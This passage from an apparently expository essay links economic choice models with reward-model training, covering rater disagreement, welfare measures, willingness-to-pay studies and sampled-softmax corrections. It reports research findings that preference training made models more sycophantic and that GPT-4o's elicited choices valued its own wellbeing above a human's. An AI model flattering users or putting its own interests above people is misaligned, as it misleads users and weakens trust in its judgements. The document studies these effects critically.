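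Developers can also get the missing information by asking the same person again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, list three explanations for an even split: everyone chooses at random, people hold firm and opposite views, or people see no difference but the interface forces them to pick. Random errors call for averaging, firm disagreement for personalization, and hidden ties for a clearer question.

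Asking a rater to judge the same pair twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters. In both populations above, two different raters disagree about answers one unit apart 45 percent of the time. A single rater judging the same pair twice contradicts herself 21 percent of the time in the first population and 38 percent in the second. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates measures exactly the lasting part of the disagreement. The developer has to let raters abstain to find hidden ties. When 70 percent choose A in a forced choice, as many as 60 percent may have no preference.

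Their tests use only synthetic data that obey the theory, which assumes that a rater judges the pair afresh the second time. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, noise in that answer will look like a firm preference, so the second question should be asked much later or disguised.

### Close answers and hidden flaws

Repetition doesn't help when the rater misses the same thing every time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds that a rater prefers A to B as

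$$d+a\,(R_A-R_B),$$

where $R$ is the reward she would assign after careful thought, $a$ is the attention she gives this pair, and $d$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the more confident one. An even split can mean that two answers are equally good. It can also mean that one of them contains a serious error that hardly anybody noticed.

Differences in attention can reverse a ranking even if most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is really better than B, and B better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and A to C 60 percent of the time, because A's advantages are subtle. They prefer B to C 88 percent of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, and so does the Borda rule, because B's average win rate is 64 percent and A's is 60. The raters all agree about what a good answer is, so the cause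 differs from the pooling problem, but we can't tell the two causes apart from the percentages alone.

A more flexible reward model would not fix this. Xing proves that if the default can vary from pair to pair, any rewards can fit any set of percentages. Without defaults, any rewards that rank the majority's choice higher in every pair still fit, given suitable levels of attention. A single label gives information only about the product of attention and the reward gap. Even if the developer knows how attentive raters are, finding out which answer is better takes about a hundred times as many labels when raters are a tenth as attentive.

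The evidence from real votes is modest. In Xing's analysis of 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, no single set of scores could account for all the results. Cycles made up 4.2 percent of the variation, compared with about 2.5 percent expected by chance. The misfit was tiny in practical terms and weakened when ties counted as half a win for each model. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes across users and prompts could also have caused it.

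Data other than the labels can help. In one experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The sensitivity of their choices to the true difference varied sixfold across people. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is much simpler than judging an essay, and nobody has shown that response times would expose a hidden error in an essay. Annotation platforms usually record response times, so testing this would take little extra work.

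### What policy training can do without

A reward model may not need to recover anybody's utility, because it is used to produce a good language model. Skalse and colleagues agree that identifying the reward completely is often unnecessary, and they give an exact condition for when data are good enough for a purpose. Any two rewards that would have produced the same data must also lead to the same result.

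The unknown level passes this test for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes $Z(x)$ but not the trained probabilities. It fails the test for an agent if the scores apply to single steps, since each step affects the next situation, as it did for the engine's owner. Comparing whole runs from the same starting point avoids this problem. The level also matters if a developer applies one cut-off to all prompts, for example to decide when the chatbot should say that it has no good answer.

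An unknown common scale is harmless too, because the best policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to the penalty weight, and developers tune that weight by trial anyway. If the scale differs between prompts, the model moves further from the reference on some prompts than on others, unless an algorithm such as GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt. Differences in scale between raters are harder to remove because they affect how much each rater counts in the pooled score.

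Correlation mostly doesn't matter if the chatbot gives one answer and the aim is the highest average utility. When tastes are normally distributed, pairwise comparisons still identify the order of the average utilities, which the sign estimator relies on. They don't identify the size of the gaps between those averages, which determines how far a penalized policy should move. A developer who wants to offer two different drafts, or to predict a user's next choice from earlier ones, needs to know the correlations.

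The reply fails for raters who want different things. If training on anonymous comparisons could find the policy with the highest average reward, the developer could recover that average from the policy, as Rawat did with the engine. But anonymous comparisons don't in general determine that average, so training on them can't find the policy either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes this argument and finds that even minimal information about the annotators helps substantially, and that complete feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the best policy.

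It also doesn't help with uneven attention. If raters paid equal attention to every pair, attention would only add another common scale factor. When they overlook one kind of flaw, two reward functions that lead to very different chatbots fit the same labels, and training may favour answers whose faults are hard to see. Xing therefore advises developers to be most suspicious of near-even splits where safety is at stake, and to help raters see the difference instead of collecting more votes.

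## Money values and welfare

A city deciding whether to build a bus lane has to compare its benefits with its construction cost in dollars. Economists therefore report ratios of coefficients, such as the commuter's 35 cents a minute, because the unknown scale cancels in the ratio. A chatbot developer doesn't need to remove the scale, because tuning the penalty weight compensates for it.

### From scores to consumer surplus

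A ratio puts a price on one attribute. To put a price on a change in the options themselves, economists calculate how much utility a person can expect from her best option. In the derivation of the logit, a group of options behaved like one option whose utility follows a Gumbel distribution shifted to $V^*=\ln\sum_i e^{V_i}$. If the group contains every option, that utility is the highest one she can get. A Gumbel variable shifted to $V^*$ has a mean of $V^*+0.577$, so

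$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big]=\ln\sum_i e^{V_i}+0.577.$$

Economists call the first term the logsum. The constant disappears when they compare two situations. If $\alpha$ is the utility of a dollar, the average gain in money, or change in consumer surplus, is

$$\Delta CS=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\ln\sum_i e^{V_i^{\text{after}}}-\ln\sum_i e^{V_i^{\text{before}}}\right).$$

Before the bus lane, the commuter's car scores −1.95 and her bus −2.05, which gives a logsum of −1.306. The lane cuts ten minutes from the bus trip, which raises its score to −1.70 and the logsum to −1.124. Dividing the difference of 0.182 by 0.10 gives $1.82 a trip.

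Adding up the gains of each group gives the same number. The 47.5 percent of people who already took the bus save ten minutes each, worth $3.50, which contributes $1.66 to the average. Another 8.7 percent switch from the car. Some of them were almost ready to take the bus before and gain nearly $3.50, while others barely prefer it now and gain almost nothing. Their average gain is about $1.75, which adds the remaining 15 cents or so. Everyone else keeps driving and gains nothing.

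The red bus problem also distorts welfare estimates based on the logsum. If the city paints half its buses red and an analyst enters them as a third option, the logsum rises by 0.389, which the formula converts to a gain of $3.89 a trip for the average commuter. That is more than twice the value of the bus lane, although only the colour of the buses has changed. A nested logit with $\lambda$ near 0 gives a gain of almost zero.

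### When to trust the dollar figure

Every dollar figure depends on the price coefficient $\alpha$, so an error in it affects them all. The usual cause is endogeneity. Better products tend to cost more, so an analyst who can't observe quality will underestimate how much people mind the price. If she estimates the commuter's cost coefficient at −0.05 instead of −0.10, the value of time doubles from $21 an hour to $42. The cleanest remedy is to set prices at random in an experiment. With market data, analysts look for an instrument, such as a supplier's costs, that affects choices only through the price. In the control function method, they predict the price from the instrument and add the unexplained part to the utility formula, where it stands in for the missing quality. Another method relies on a "special regressor", a variable that shifts utility, varies very widely and is unrelated to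 the unobserved part of utility.

The formula also assumes that tastes stay the same. If people come to like buses once they ride them, the two logsums describe different preferences, and their difference doesn't measure a gain.

The last condition is that a dollar is worth the same amount of utility to a person whatever she has left to spend. Bhattacharya (2025), in *Integrability and identification in multinomial choice models*, studies what happens without it. He writes the utility of option $j$ as

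$$h_j(y-p_j)+\varepsilon_j,$$

where $y$ is income and $p_j$ is the price. If $h_j$ is a straight line with the same slope for every option, income cancels when a person compares options, and rich and poor people respond to prices in the same way. If it curves, they don't. Suppose utility rises with the logarithm of the money left over. For someone with $20 to spend today, paying $9 for the car instead of $3 for the bus costs 14 times as much utility as it does for someone with $200.

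Analysts can test for such income effects by comparing responses to two price changes. Bhattacharya proves that income has no effect on choices if and only if a one-dollar rise in the cost of driving moves as many people to the bus as a one-dollar rise in the bus fare moves to the car. In the logarithmic example, among people with $20, the rise in the cost of driving moves 1.55 times as many people as the rise in the bus fare, because a dollar matters more to someone with $11 left after driving than to someone with $17 left after taking the bus.

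He also shows how to forecast without assuming a formula for utility or a distribution for the noise. Suppose that, at the same driving cost, 40 percent of people with a certain income take the bus when the fare is $3 and 55 percent when it is $1. Then between 40 and 55 percent would take it at $2. If income effects are small, cutting the fare from $3 to $2 is worth between 40 and 55 cents to the average person in that group. The range is wide, but it requires much weaker assumptions than the logsum does.

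### What a gap of 1.5 leaves out

A reward model's scores go into a logit, but the model has no price coefficient $\alpha$ to convert them into money. If one answer scores 1.5 higher than another, the model predicts that raters will pick it 82 percent of the time. The gap doesn't measure how much better the answer is. Two birthday poems could have the same gap as two answers about a medicine's dose, although a user would pay far more to get the better answer about the medicine.

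Scores also lack an outside option, such as closing the chat or asking a pharmacist. If two answers both give a dangerous dose, raters will prefer the more polite one and it will score higher, but a user would be better off with no answer.

RLHF contains a logsum, $\tau\ln Z(x)$, which cancels in DPO. It equals the highest penalized reward that any policy can reach on a prompt, and was 0.55 in the earlier example with three answers. But the sum runs over texts the model could write, not things the user could choose. The logsum also can't be compared between prompts, because adding 5 to every score for one prompt would raise its logsum by 5.

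A developer could supply the missing unit by attaching random prices to the answers that raters compare. The model would be

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B-\alpha\,(p_A-p_B)\big),$$

with a separate $\alpha$ for each kind of prompt. If $\alpha$ were 15 per dollar for poems and 0.3 for medical questions, a gap of 1.5 would be worth 10 cents for a poem and $5 for a medical answer. The developer sets the prices, so they can't be related to unobserved quality. The raters would have to spend their own money, though, and care about the answers.

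### What people would pay, or wait, for an answer

Some researchers have started to measure what AI responses are worth to users. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The four were an ordinary Llama model, the same model after DPO on everybody's pooled ratings, a version trained on the person's own ratings as well, and a Llama model whose prompt described the person. Participants then named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from $0 to $10.

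The bids used a mechanism that sets the price at random. A person buys if the price is below her bid, and she pays the price, not the bid, so she has no reason to misstate her value. But these purchases were hypothetical, which removes most of the incentive to bid truthfully.

| Compared with ordinary Llama | Rating out of 100 | Odds of being ranked first | Weekly bid | Dollars per unit of score |
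|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings | +4.33 | × 1.6 | +$0.33 | 0.70 |
| Also trained on the person's own ratings | +5.78 | × 1.7 | +$0.43 | 0.81 |
| Prompt describing the person | −3.61 | × 0.8 | −$0.22 | 0.99 |

The last column divides each bid by the logarithm of the odds, which is the gap between the two models' logit scores. The three figures are fairly close, so a unit of score seems to be worth between 70 cents and a dollar a week. This rough unit applies to whole assistants and can't be used for single answers. A gap of 1.5 would be about twice the largest gap between any two models in the study.

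Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, ran a conventional choice experiment on 1,999 American users of AI assistants. In each of six questions, respondents chose one of two hypothetical plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether human reviewers read the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Willingness to pay, estimated as a ratio of logit coefficients, was highest for keeping human reviewers out, at $11.20 a month, and was higher still when the task was sensitive.

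Zou works for a company, Profound, and the choices were hypothetical. The estimates also leave out cases where respondents chose "neither". If the logit's assumptions hold, this doesn't bias the ratios, but the model can't predict how many people would refuse both plans, which a welfare calculation needs. None of the attributes described the quality of the answers. Adding one, such as the number of factual errors in 100 answers, would let developers estimate how much people would pay for accuracy.

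Users also give up time to get answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a site run by the French government where visitors compare two anonymous models. When a provider's servers were congested, answers of the same length from the same model took longer to arrive. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers did not win detectably more or fewer votes, but each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Votes can't reveal this effect when both answers are slow, but follow-up questions can, because they show how often people take the outside option of leaving.

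Votes on the same site can depend on how an answer is displayed as well as on its text. When a model had already answered a prompt, the site randomly showed the visitor either a new answer as it was being written or a stored one all at once. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. The same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared at once, a gap of about 1.2 in logit terms. Visitors also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

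### Willingness to pay in a language model's choices

Researchers have also applied the economists' method to language models' choices. In *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025), a model plays a driver with a given age, education and wage and ranks 13 ways to make a trip. A rank-ordered logit then converts the rankings into a value of time.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to book hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in seven attributes taken from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, including price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers randomly paired all 480 possible rooms into 240 choices and fitted a logit to each model's answers. The table shows the implied value of each feature in Hong Kong dollars (HK$100 is about US$13).

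| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

These figures show why the ratio is useful. Gemini's coefficient for the hotel club was five times as large as Llama's because Gemini's choices were much more consistent, but the money value implied by Gemini's choices was less than half of that implied by Llama's.

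They also show where the ratio stops making sense. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so the data can't show whether Llama would pay HK$1,874 for the club. Values like that depend entirely on the assumption that utility is linear in price. The problem was much worse when the prompt said the user was on a business trip and the company would pay for everything. Price then hardly affected Gemini's choices, and dividing by the tiny price coefficient gave HK$92,562 a night for the club, about US$12,000. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so there was no trade-off to estimate.

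Wording mattered about as much as the features. Llama's value for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when the prompt no longer explained that the club included breakfast and evening cocktails. A longer description of the view nearly doubled Gemini's value for it and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions. Smaller models failed altogether, often by choosing whichever room came first or by preferring higher prices.

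Reusens and colleagues sensibly use the guests' values only as a reference, since those values come from one hotel a decade earlier. The models' values describe how an assistant would spend a user's money, and the user may have quite different tastes, so these values don't measure anybody's welfare.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used choices to compare things that have no price. They repeatedly asked language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, in both orders, and fitted a model with normal errors in which each outcome has its own average utility and its own variance. For $N$ units of some good $X$, such as lives saved in one country, they then fitted the curve

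$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. If $N$ lives in country $i$ have utility $a \ln N + b_i$, with the same $a$ for both countries, one life in country 2 is worth $e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$ lives in country 1. By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly 10 American lives, and that GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's.

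The exponential makes these rates sensitive to $a$. With $a=1$, a rate of 10 requires a utility gap of 2.3. With $a=0.2$, it requires a gap of only 0.46, at which the model picks one life over the other about 63 percent of the time if each utility has a variance of 1. So a modest preference can turn into an extreme exchange rate if the model's choices respond weakly to the number of lives, just as a weak response to price produced a very high money value for the hotel club.

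A critic who reran the experiment pointed out that the question never said that saving one group meant letting the other die, so a model could take it as a question about which piece of news was better. When the critic stated both consequences, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. One of the researchers replied that they had meant to ask about news, and that the rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

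*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested how the rates change with the setting in which a model is used. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median. When the setting was a school, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. The same was true for two regions when the setting was a vlog, and for none in any other setting. A factor of 1.89 is too small to explain a tenfold difference between countries on its own, but a difference that mostly disappears when the question is clearer is weak evidence of a stable value.

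### Is a reward a measure of welfare?

The argument that a reward model's output measures welfare starts with the logit. If raters choose by utility plus Gumbel noise, a reward model estimates their utility up to its level and scale, and economists use utilities inferred in the same way to value roads. In *PRISM-X*, bids and ratings ranked the four models in the same order, and in 72 percent of conversations, the model a person rated highest also got their highest bid. On this view, the reward is an incomplete welfare measure that a developer could complete by adding prices and an outside option.

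The argument against this is that a preference for an answer is often a poor guide to whether the answer helped. A commuter who takes the bus every day finds out whether it suits her, but someone who asks a chatbot about her business plan may learn only months later that its praise was misplaced, and a paid rater never learns. In *PRISM-X*, training on preferences made the models more sycophantic by half a point on a ten-point scale. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length and other traits. By those figures, flattery accounts for about one of the four to six rating points the trained models gained. Users' bids may also include a payment for flattery, so adding a price wouldn't solve this.

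Many engineers would say that a reward was never meant to measure welfare. Rawat notes that engineers typically take the objective as given and look for the best policy for it. The reward is then a training tool, and the developer judges it by the model it produces. This describes current practice better than treating the reward as a measure of welfare, and the reward's lack of a unit does no harm during training. But the developer then needs another way to find out whether users are better off, such as following up on what happened after they took the model's advice.

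Measuring the benefit in money would also raise a question of fairness. If utility rises with the logarithm of income, a person with ten times the income will pay about ten times as much for the same improvement, so a chatbot trained to maximize total willingness to pay would mostly serve the rich. Transport planners can avoid this problem by using one value of time for all travellers, such as the federal figure of $21.80 an hour. A developer could similarly give less weight to a rich user's dollar, but would have to choose the weights, because choice data cannot determine them.

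## Training on a sample of the alternatives

The logsum and the denominator of every logit probability both include a sum over every option a person has. This is easy to compute when the options are a car and a bus, but a family moving to a large city may have 100,000 homes to choose from, and a music service offers millions of songs. Fitting a logit to such choices would require scoring every option for every recorded choice at each step of the search for the best coefficients.

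When there are too many alternatives to fit a model to all of them, economists and machine-learning researchers both keep the chosen option, add a few others, and fit the model to the smaller set. The estimates are right only if the analyst accounts for how the other options were sampled.

### McFadden's correction

In 1978 McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, showed how to do this. The shortest derivation, which Moshe Ben-Akiva and Steven Lerman gave in 1985, uses Bayes' rule. Let $\pi(D\mid i)$ be the probability that the analyst ends up with the small set $D$ when the person chose option $i$. If $D$ contains A and B, either the person chose A and the analyst drew B, or the person chose B and the analyst drew A. Bayes' rule weighs these possibilities:

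$$P(i\mid D)=\frac{\pi(D\mid i)\,P(i)}{\sum_{j\in D}\pi(D\mid j)\,P(j)}.$$

Each $P(j)$ on the right is a logit probability over the full set of options, and they all have the same enormous denominator. It cancels, much as $Z(x)$ cancels in DPO, and leaves

$$P(i\mid D)=\frac{e^{V_i+\ln\pi(D\mid i)}}{\sum_{j\in D}e^{V_j+\ln\pi(D\mid j)}}.$$

This is a logit on the small set, with a known number added to each score. McFadden proved that its estimates approach the true values as the number of recorded choices grows. The analyst must know $\pi$, and the sampling method must be able to produce the same set whichever of its members the person chose. If the analyst draws the extra options with equal probability, $\pi(D\mid j)$ is the same for every $j$, so the correction cancels too.

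Sampling alternatives with equal probability is often inefficient. Few people travel 80 kilometres to buy bread, so including a shop that far away adds little information about how shoppers trade distance against price. Modellers therefore sample likelier options more often, and then must correct for the unequal probabilities.

Suppose 12,000 families choose among three neighbourhoods. Half choose A, a quarter choose B and a quarter choose C, so A's true score is ln 2, or 0.69, above the others. For each family, the analyst draws one neighbourhood to compare with the chosen one, and draws A ten times as often as either B or C. If the draw repeats the family's own choice, the analyst discards the record. Of the 6,000 families who chose A, 500 are paired with B. Of the 3,000 who chose B, 2,500 are paired with A.

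| Pair | Chose the first | Chose the second | Score gap, uncorrected | Score gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 500 | 2,500 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| A and C | 500 | 2,500 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| B and C | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |

Without the correction, the most popular neighbourhood comes last. For the pair A and B, $\pi(D\mid A)$ is the chance of drawing B, or 1/12, and $\pi(D\mid B)$ is the chance of drawing A, or 10/12. Their logarithms differ by 2.30, which is the error in the uncorrected gap.

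The analyst can also sample by group, for instance by recording the home a family chose and one random home from every other community. Each sampled home then represents all the homes in its community, so McFadden's formula adds the logarithm of that number to the home's score. This adds 9.2 for a town of 10,000 homes and 4.6 for a village of 100. If the model has a separate constant for each community, the constants can absorb this effect and the other coefficients remain usable. But each community's constant then reflects both its appeal and its size, and McFadden warns against misreading it.

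In theory, one unchosen option per choice is enough, given sufficient data, but a small set contains few comparisons, so the estimates are noisier. Dekker, Bansal and Huo (2025), in *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives in multinomial logit*, cite a rule of thumb from transport research that the sample should include at least an eighth of the options and preferably a quarter.

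### The same correction in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers ran into the problem in language modelling. The neural models of the early 2000s predicted the next word with a softmax over the whole vocabulary, and had to run the network once for every word in it. Each training step raises the score of the word that actually occurred and lowers the score of every word in the vocabulary in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Lowering the scores takes nearly all the time.

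In *Quick Training of Probabilistic Neural Nets by Importance Sampling* (2003), Bengio and Senecal estimated the sum over the whole vocabulary from a few sampled words. They drew the words from a simple distribution $Q$, such as word frequency in ordinary text, and weighted each by $e^{V}/Q$, where $V$ is the model's score for the word. Dividing by $Q$ keeps common words from counting too heavily. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and the resulting loss is now known as a sampled softmax.

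A report from the same year, *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Senécal and Bengio, 2003), adjusted $Q$ during training to keep it close to the model's own predictions. With a vocabulary of 14,847 words, the sampled version predicted new text as well after 26 hours of training as the full version did after 113 days.

The weight $e^{V}/Q$ equals $e^{V-\ln Q}$, so using it subtracts $\ln Q$ from each score. McFadden's correction, which adds $\ln\pi(D\mid j)$, has the same effect if the analyst draws the extra options independently. In that case $\pi(D\mid j)$, the probability of getting $D$ when the person chose $j$, is the product of the drawing probabilities of everything in $D$ except $j$, which is proportional to $1/Q(j)$.

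Language models have since switched to vocabularies of word pieces, which are small enough for the full softmax. Recommender systems still need samples because their catalogues run to millions of items. They commonly process many users at once and treat the items that other users chose as the options each user rejected. This adds almost no computation because the system has already computed those items' representations. But items appear as rejected options in proportion to their popularity, so training pushes the scores of popular items down too far.

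The remedy is to subtract the logarithm of each item's frequency, which recommender engineers call the logQ correction. According to *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025), this is standard practice at Google, Pinterest, ByteDance and Kuaishou, though academic work has largely overlooked it. Their system for a music streaming platform learns from more than 300 billion interactions and compares each chosen item with 16,384 others. They tested it on a catalogue of about two million items, for which the transport rule of thumb would require at least 250,000 alternatives. A recommender can use less than one percent of the catalogue because it learns from so many recorded choices, each with a fresh sample.

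### What an uncorrected score measures

Leaving out the correction does not make a score meaningless. The fitted score absorbs the missing term and becomes, up to a constant,

$$s_j=\ln\frac{P(j)}{Q(j)},$$

the logarithm of how much more often the person chooses an item than the sampling procedure draws it.

Suppose one hit makes up 3 percent of all plays on a music service and 3 percent of a jazz fan's plays, while an obscure recording makes up 0.05 percent of all plays and 0.5 percent of hers. If the service trains its model on alternatives sampled in proportion to their popularity, the uncorrected scores are ln(3/3) = 0 for the hit and ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.3 for the obscure recording. These scores rank the obscure recording first, although she is six times as likely to play the hit next. That ranking is wrong for predicting her next song but right for finding music that suits her more than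 it suits other people.

Two well-known training methods differ on just this point. Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation in 2010. It mixes each real example with $k$ random ones from a known distribution $Q$ and trains a model to tell them apart. An item $x$ is real with probability

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(x)+k\,Q(x)}=\sigma\big(\ln P(x)-\ln kQ(x)\big),$$

which is a binary logit. Because the method subtracts the known term $\ln kQ(x)$ inside the formula, the score it learns is $\ln P(x)$ itself.

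The word2vec program, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, used a simpler version called negative sampling that drops the term. Its scores therefore measure how strongly words are associated. If "the" makes up 5 percent of all words and 5 percent of the words near "guitar", appearing there doesn't raise its score, while a rare word like "fretboard" scores much higher for appearing there. This is useful for learning what words mean, but predicting the next word requires accounting for how common "the" is.

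InfoNCE, a loss that Aaron van den Oord and colleagues proposed in 2018, also trains on a sample of the alternatives, using a softmax over one true match and many randomly drawn candidates. Researchers use losses of this type to match pictures with captions. A bland caption such as "a nice photo" fits almost any picture, and dividing by its overall frequency stops it from being the best match for all of them.

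Reward data can produce this ratio by accident, as in the earlier example of a developer who always counts an expert's answer as better than a language model's.

### A dispute about the chosen item

Khrylchenko and colleagues argue that the usual logQ correction contains a mistake. Its derivation treats every item in the small set as a random draw, but the chosen item is always there. The training steps therefore differ on average from those of the full softmax. Their alternative loss for a user $u$ who chose item $p$ is

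$$-\big(1-P(p\mid u)\big)\,\ln\frac{e^{V_p}}{\sum_{d}e^{V_d-\ln Q'(d)}},$$

where the sum runs over the sampled items only and $Q'$ is the sampling distribution without the chosen item. The factor in front shrinks when the model already expects the user's choice, so training concentrates on the choices it gets wrong. The new loss beat the standard correction consistently on two public datasets and on the music platform's own data.

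When the sampled items are independent draws, the standard corrected loss is the same as McFadden's likelihood, apart from a constant. By McFadden's theorem, minimizing it recovers the true scores given enough data, even if the analyst samples only one extra item. The supposed mistake doesn't prevent this, because Bayes' rule already accounts for the chosen option always being present.

The new loss has no such guarantee for small samples. In the neighbourhood example, if the analyst draws one of the other two at random, the standard loss correctly estimates that A is twice as popular as B, while the new loss estimates that it is 2.73 times as popular.

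This error shrinks as the sample grows, and a recommender samples thousands of items. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true scores. A recommender that scores each song by the dot product of a short user vector and a short song vector can only approximate them, and the best approximation then depends on the loss. Closely approximating the full softmax may then be the better aim, which would explain why the new loss did better in tests. For a small choice model with a handful of sampled options, McFadden's version is safer.

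### Two inventions, 25 years apart

Nothing in the citations suggests that either field borrowed the idea from the other. Senécal and Bengio cite work in statistics and neural networks but no economics. Khrylchenko and colleagues trace the logQ correction back to Bengio and Senécal and no further. Dekker and colleagues, who revisited McFadden's correction in a transport journal in 2025, cite no machine-learning work on sampling. These are only a few papers, so somebody may have noticed the connection elsewhere, but the main lines of work seem to have developed separately.

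Both fields have missed useful results by working separately. Recommender engineers could have had a proof that their correction works with small samples, and learned earlier when it fails. Choice modellers could have used the engineers' methods for very large catalogues, such as reusing other people's choices as the sample, or estimating popularity with a compact running count when an exact count would take too much memory.

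### Why the result needs IIA

McFadden's formula relies on IIA because the common denominator has to cancel. In a nested logit, an option's probability also contains a sum over all the options in its nest. These sums differ between nests, so they don't cancel, and an analyst with only a sample of the options can't compute them.

Several economists, including John Rust, nevertheless applied McFadden's correction to nested logits unchanged. Guevara and Ben-Akiva, in *Sampling of Alternatives in Multivariate Extreme Value (MEV) Models*, show how poorly this can work. They simulated 2,000 people choosing among 1,005 options, with 5 in one nest and 1,000 in the other, and kept only 5 options from the large nest for each person.

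Their remedy is to estimate each nest's sum from the sampled options. If the analyst draws 5 of 1,000 at random, each gets a weight of 200. But the chosen option is always in the sample, so the right weights depend on choice probabilities that the analyst doesn't yet know. A separate random draw, used only for the sums, avoids the problem. The table compares the estimates, using the $\lambda$ of the bus example to describe the nests.

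| | True value | McFadden's correction only | Sums estimated, true weights | Sums from a separate draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an attribute | 1 | 2.57 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| $\lambda$, small nest | 0.50 | 3.77 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| $\lambda$, large nest | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With McFadden's correction alone, the attribute's estimated effect is two and a half times its true size, and one $\lambda$ is far above its upper limit of 1. Even with 500 of the 1,000 options sampled, the correction alone gives an effect of 0.75, compared with 1.00 using the estimated sums. Unlike the plain logit, the remedy also requires the number of sampled options to grow with the number of people.

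The mixed logit is a milder case. Each person's choices follow a plain logit, so McFadden's formula would hold if the analyst knew her tastes. Otherwise, the sampled set is evidence about those tastes. A cottage by the sea may be in the set because she chose it, which would suggest that she likes the sea. In principle, the analyst should therefore weight each possible taste by how likely the set would be given that taste, which again requires the full list of options.

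A companion paper, *Sampling of alternatives in Logit Mixture models* (Guevara and Ben-Akiva, 2013), shows that analysts can usually leave this weight out and still get consistent estimates. Dekker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Bayesian methods that estimate each person's tastes along with the population's. Given a person's tastes, each choice is a plain logit, so the ordinary correction is enough.

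Their simulations also show how much error sampling the options adds to conventional estimation. With 1,000 respondents who each made five choices from 100 options, a coefficient with a true value of 1 was estimated at 1.00 from the full data, 1.02 from samples of 30 options and 1.06 from samples of 10. An error of 6 percent is small, but with 10 options the confidence interval contained the true value in only 9 of 30 runs, compared with 29 of 30 for the full data. The estimate was also 1.06 with 250 respondents, so adding respondents didn't remove the error, though the wider interval in the smaller group made it harder to detect. To reduce the error, the modeller needs to sample more options.

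### Pairs made after the judgement

For reward data, it matters whether the developer made the pair before or after the rater's choice. If the developer picks two responses and then asks a rater which is better, those two are the rater's whole choice set. The comparison needs no correction and doesn't rely on IIA, even if the developer includes some responses far more often than others. This assumes that the selection doesn't depend on who is judging. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) explains that such dependence can bias the fitted preferences.

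Suppose the rater picks the best of four responses, and the developer pairs the winner with one of the other three at random. Then $\pi(D\mid i)$ is 1/3 whichever response in the pair won, so the correction cancels. The pairs give the same scores as the full choices would, but only if the choice among the four follows a logit. Near copies break that condition, as they did when the cat lovers split their vote between two messages.

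The developer's rule for picking the loser can also bias the reward model when the logit holds exactly. Suppose three of the four responses come from a strong model and one from a weak model, and all four are equally good for this prompt, so each wins a quarter of the time. To get clear contrasts, the developer uses the weak model's response as the loser whenever it didn't win, and otherwise picks one of the strong responses at random. When a given strong response wins, it is always paired with the weak one. When the weak response wins, it is paired with that strong response only a third of the time. The strong response therefore wins three out of four of their pairs, and the reward model learns a gap of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, between two equally good answers. Subtracting $\ln 3$ from the weak response's score during fitting, as McFadden's formula requires, brings the gap back to zero.

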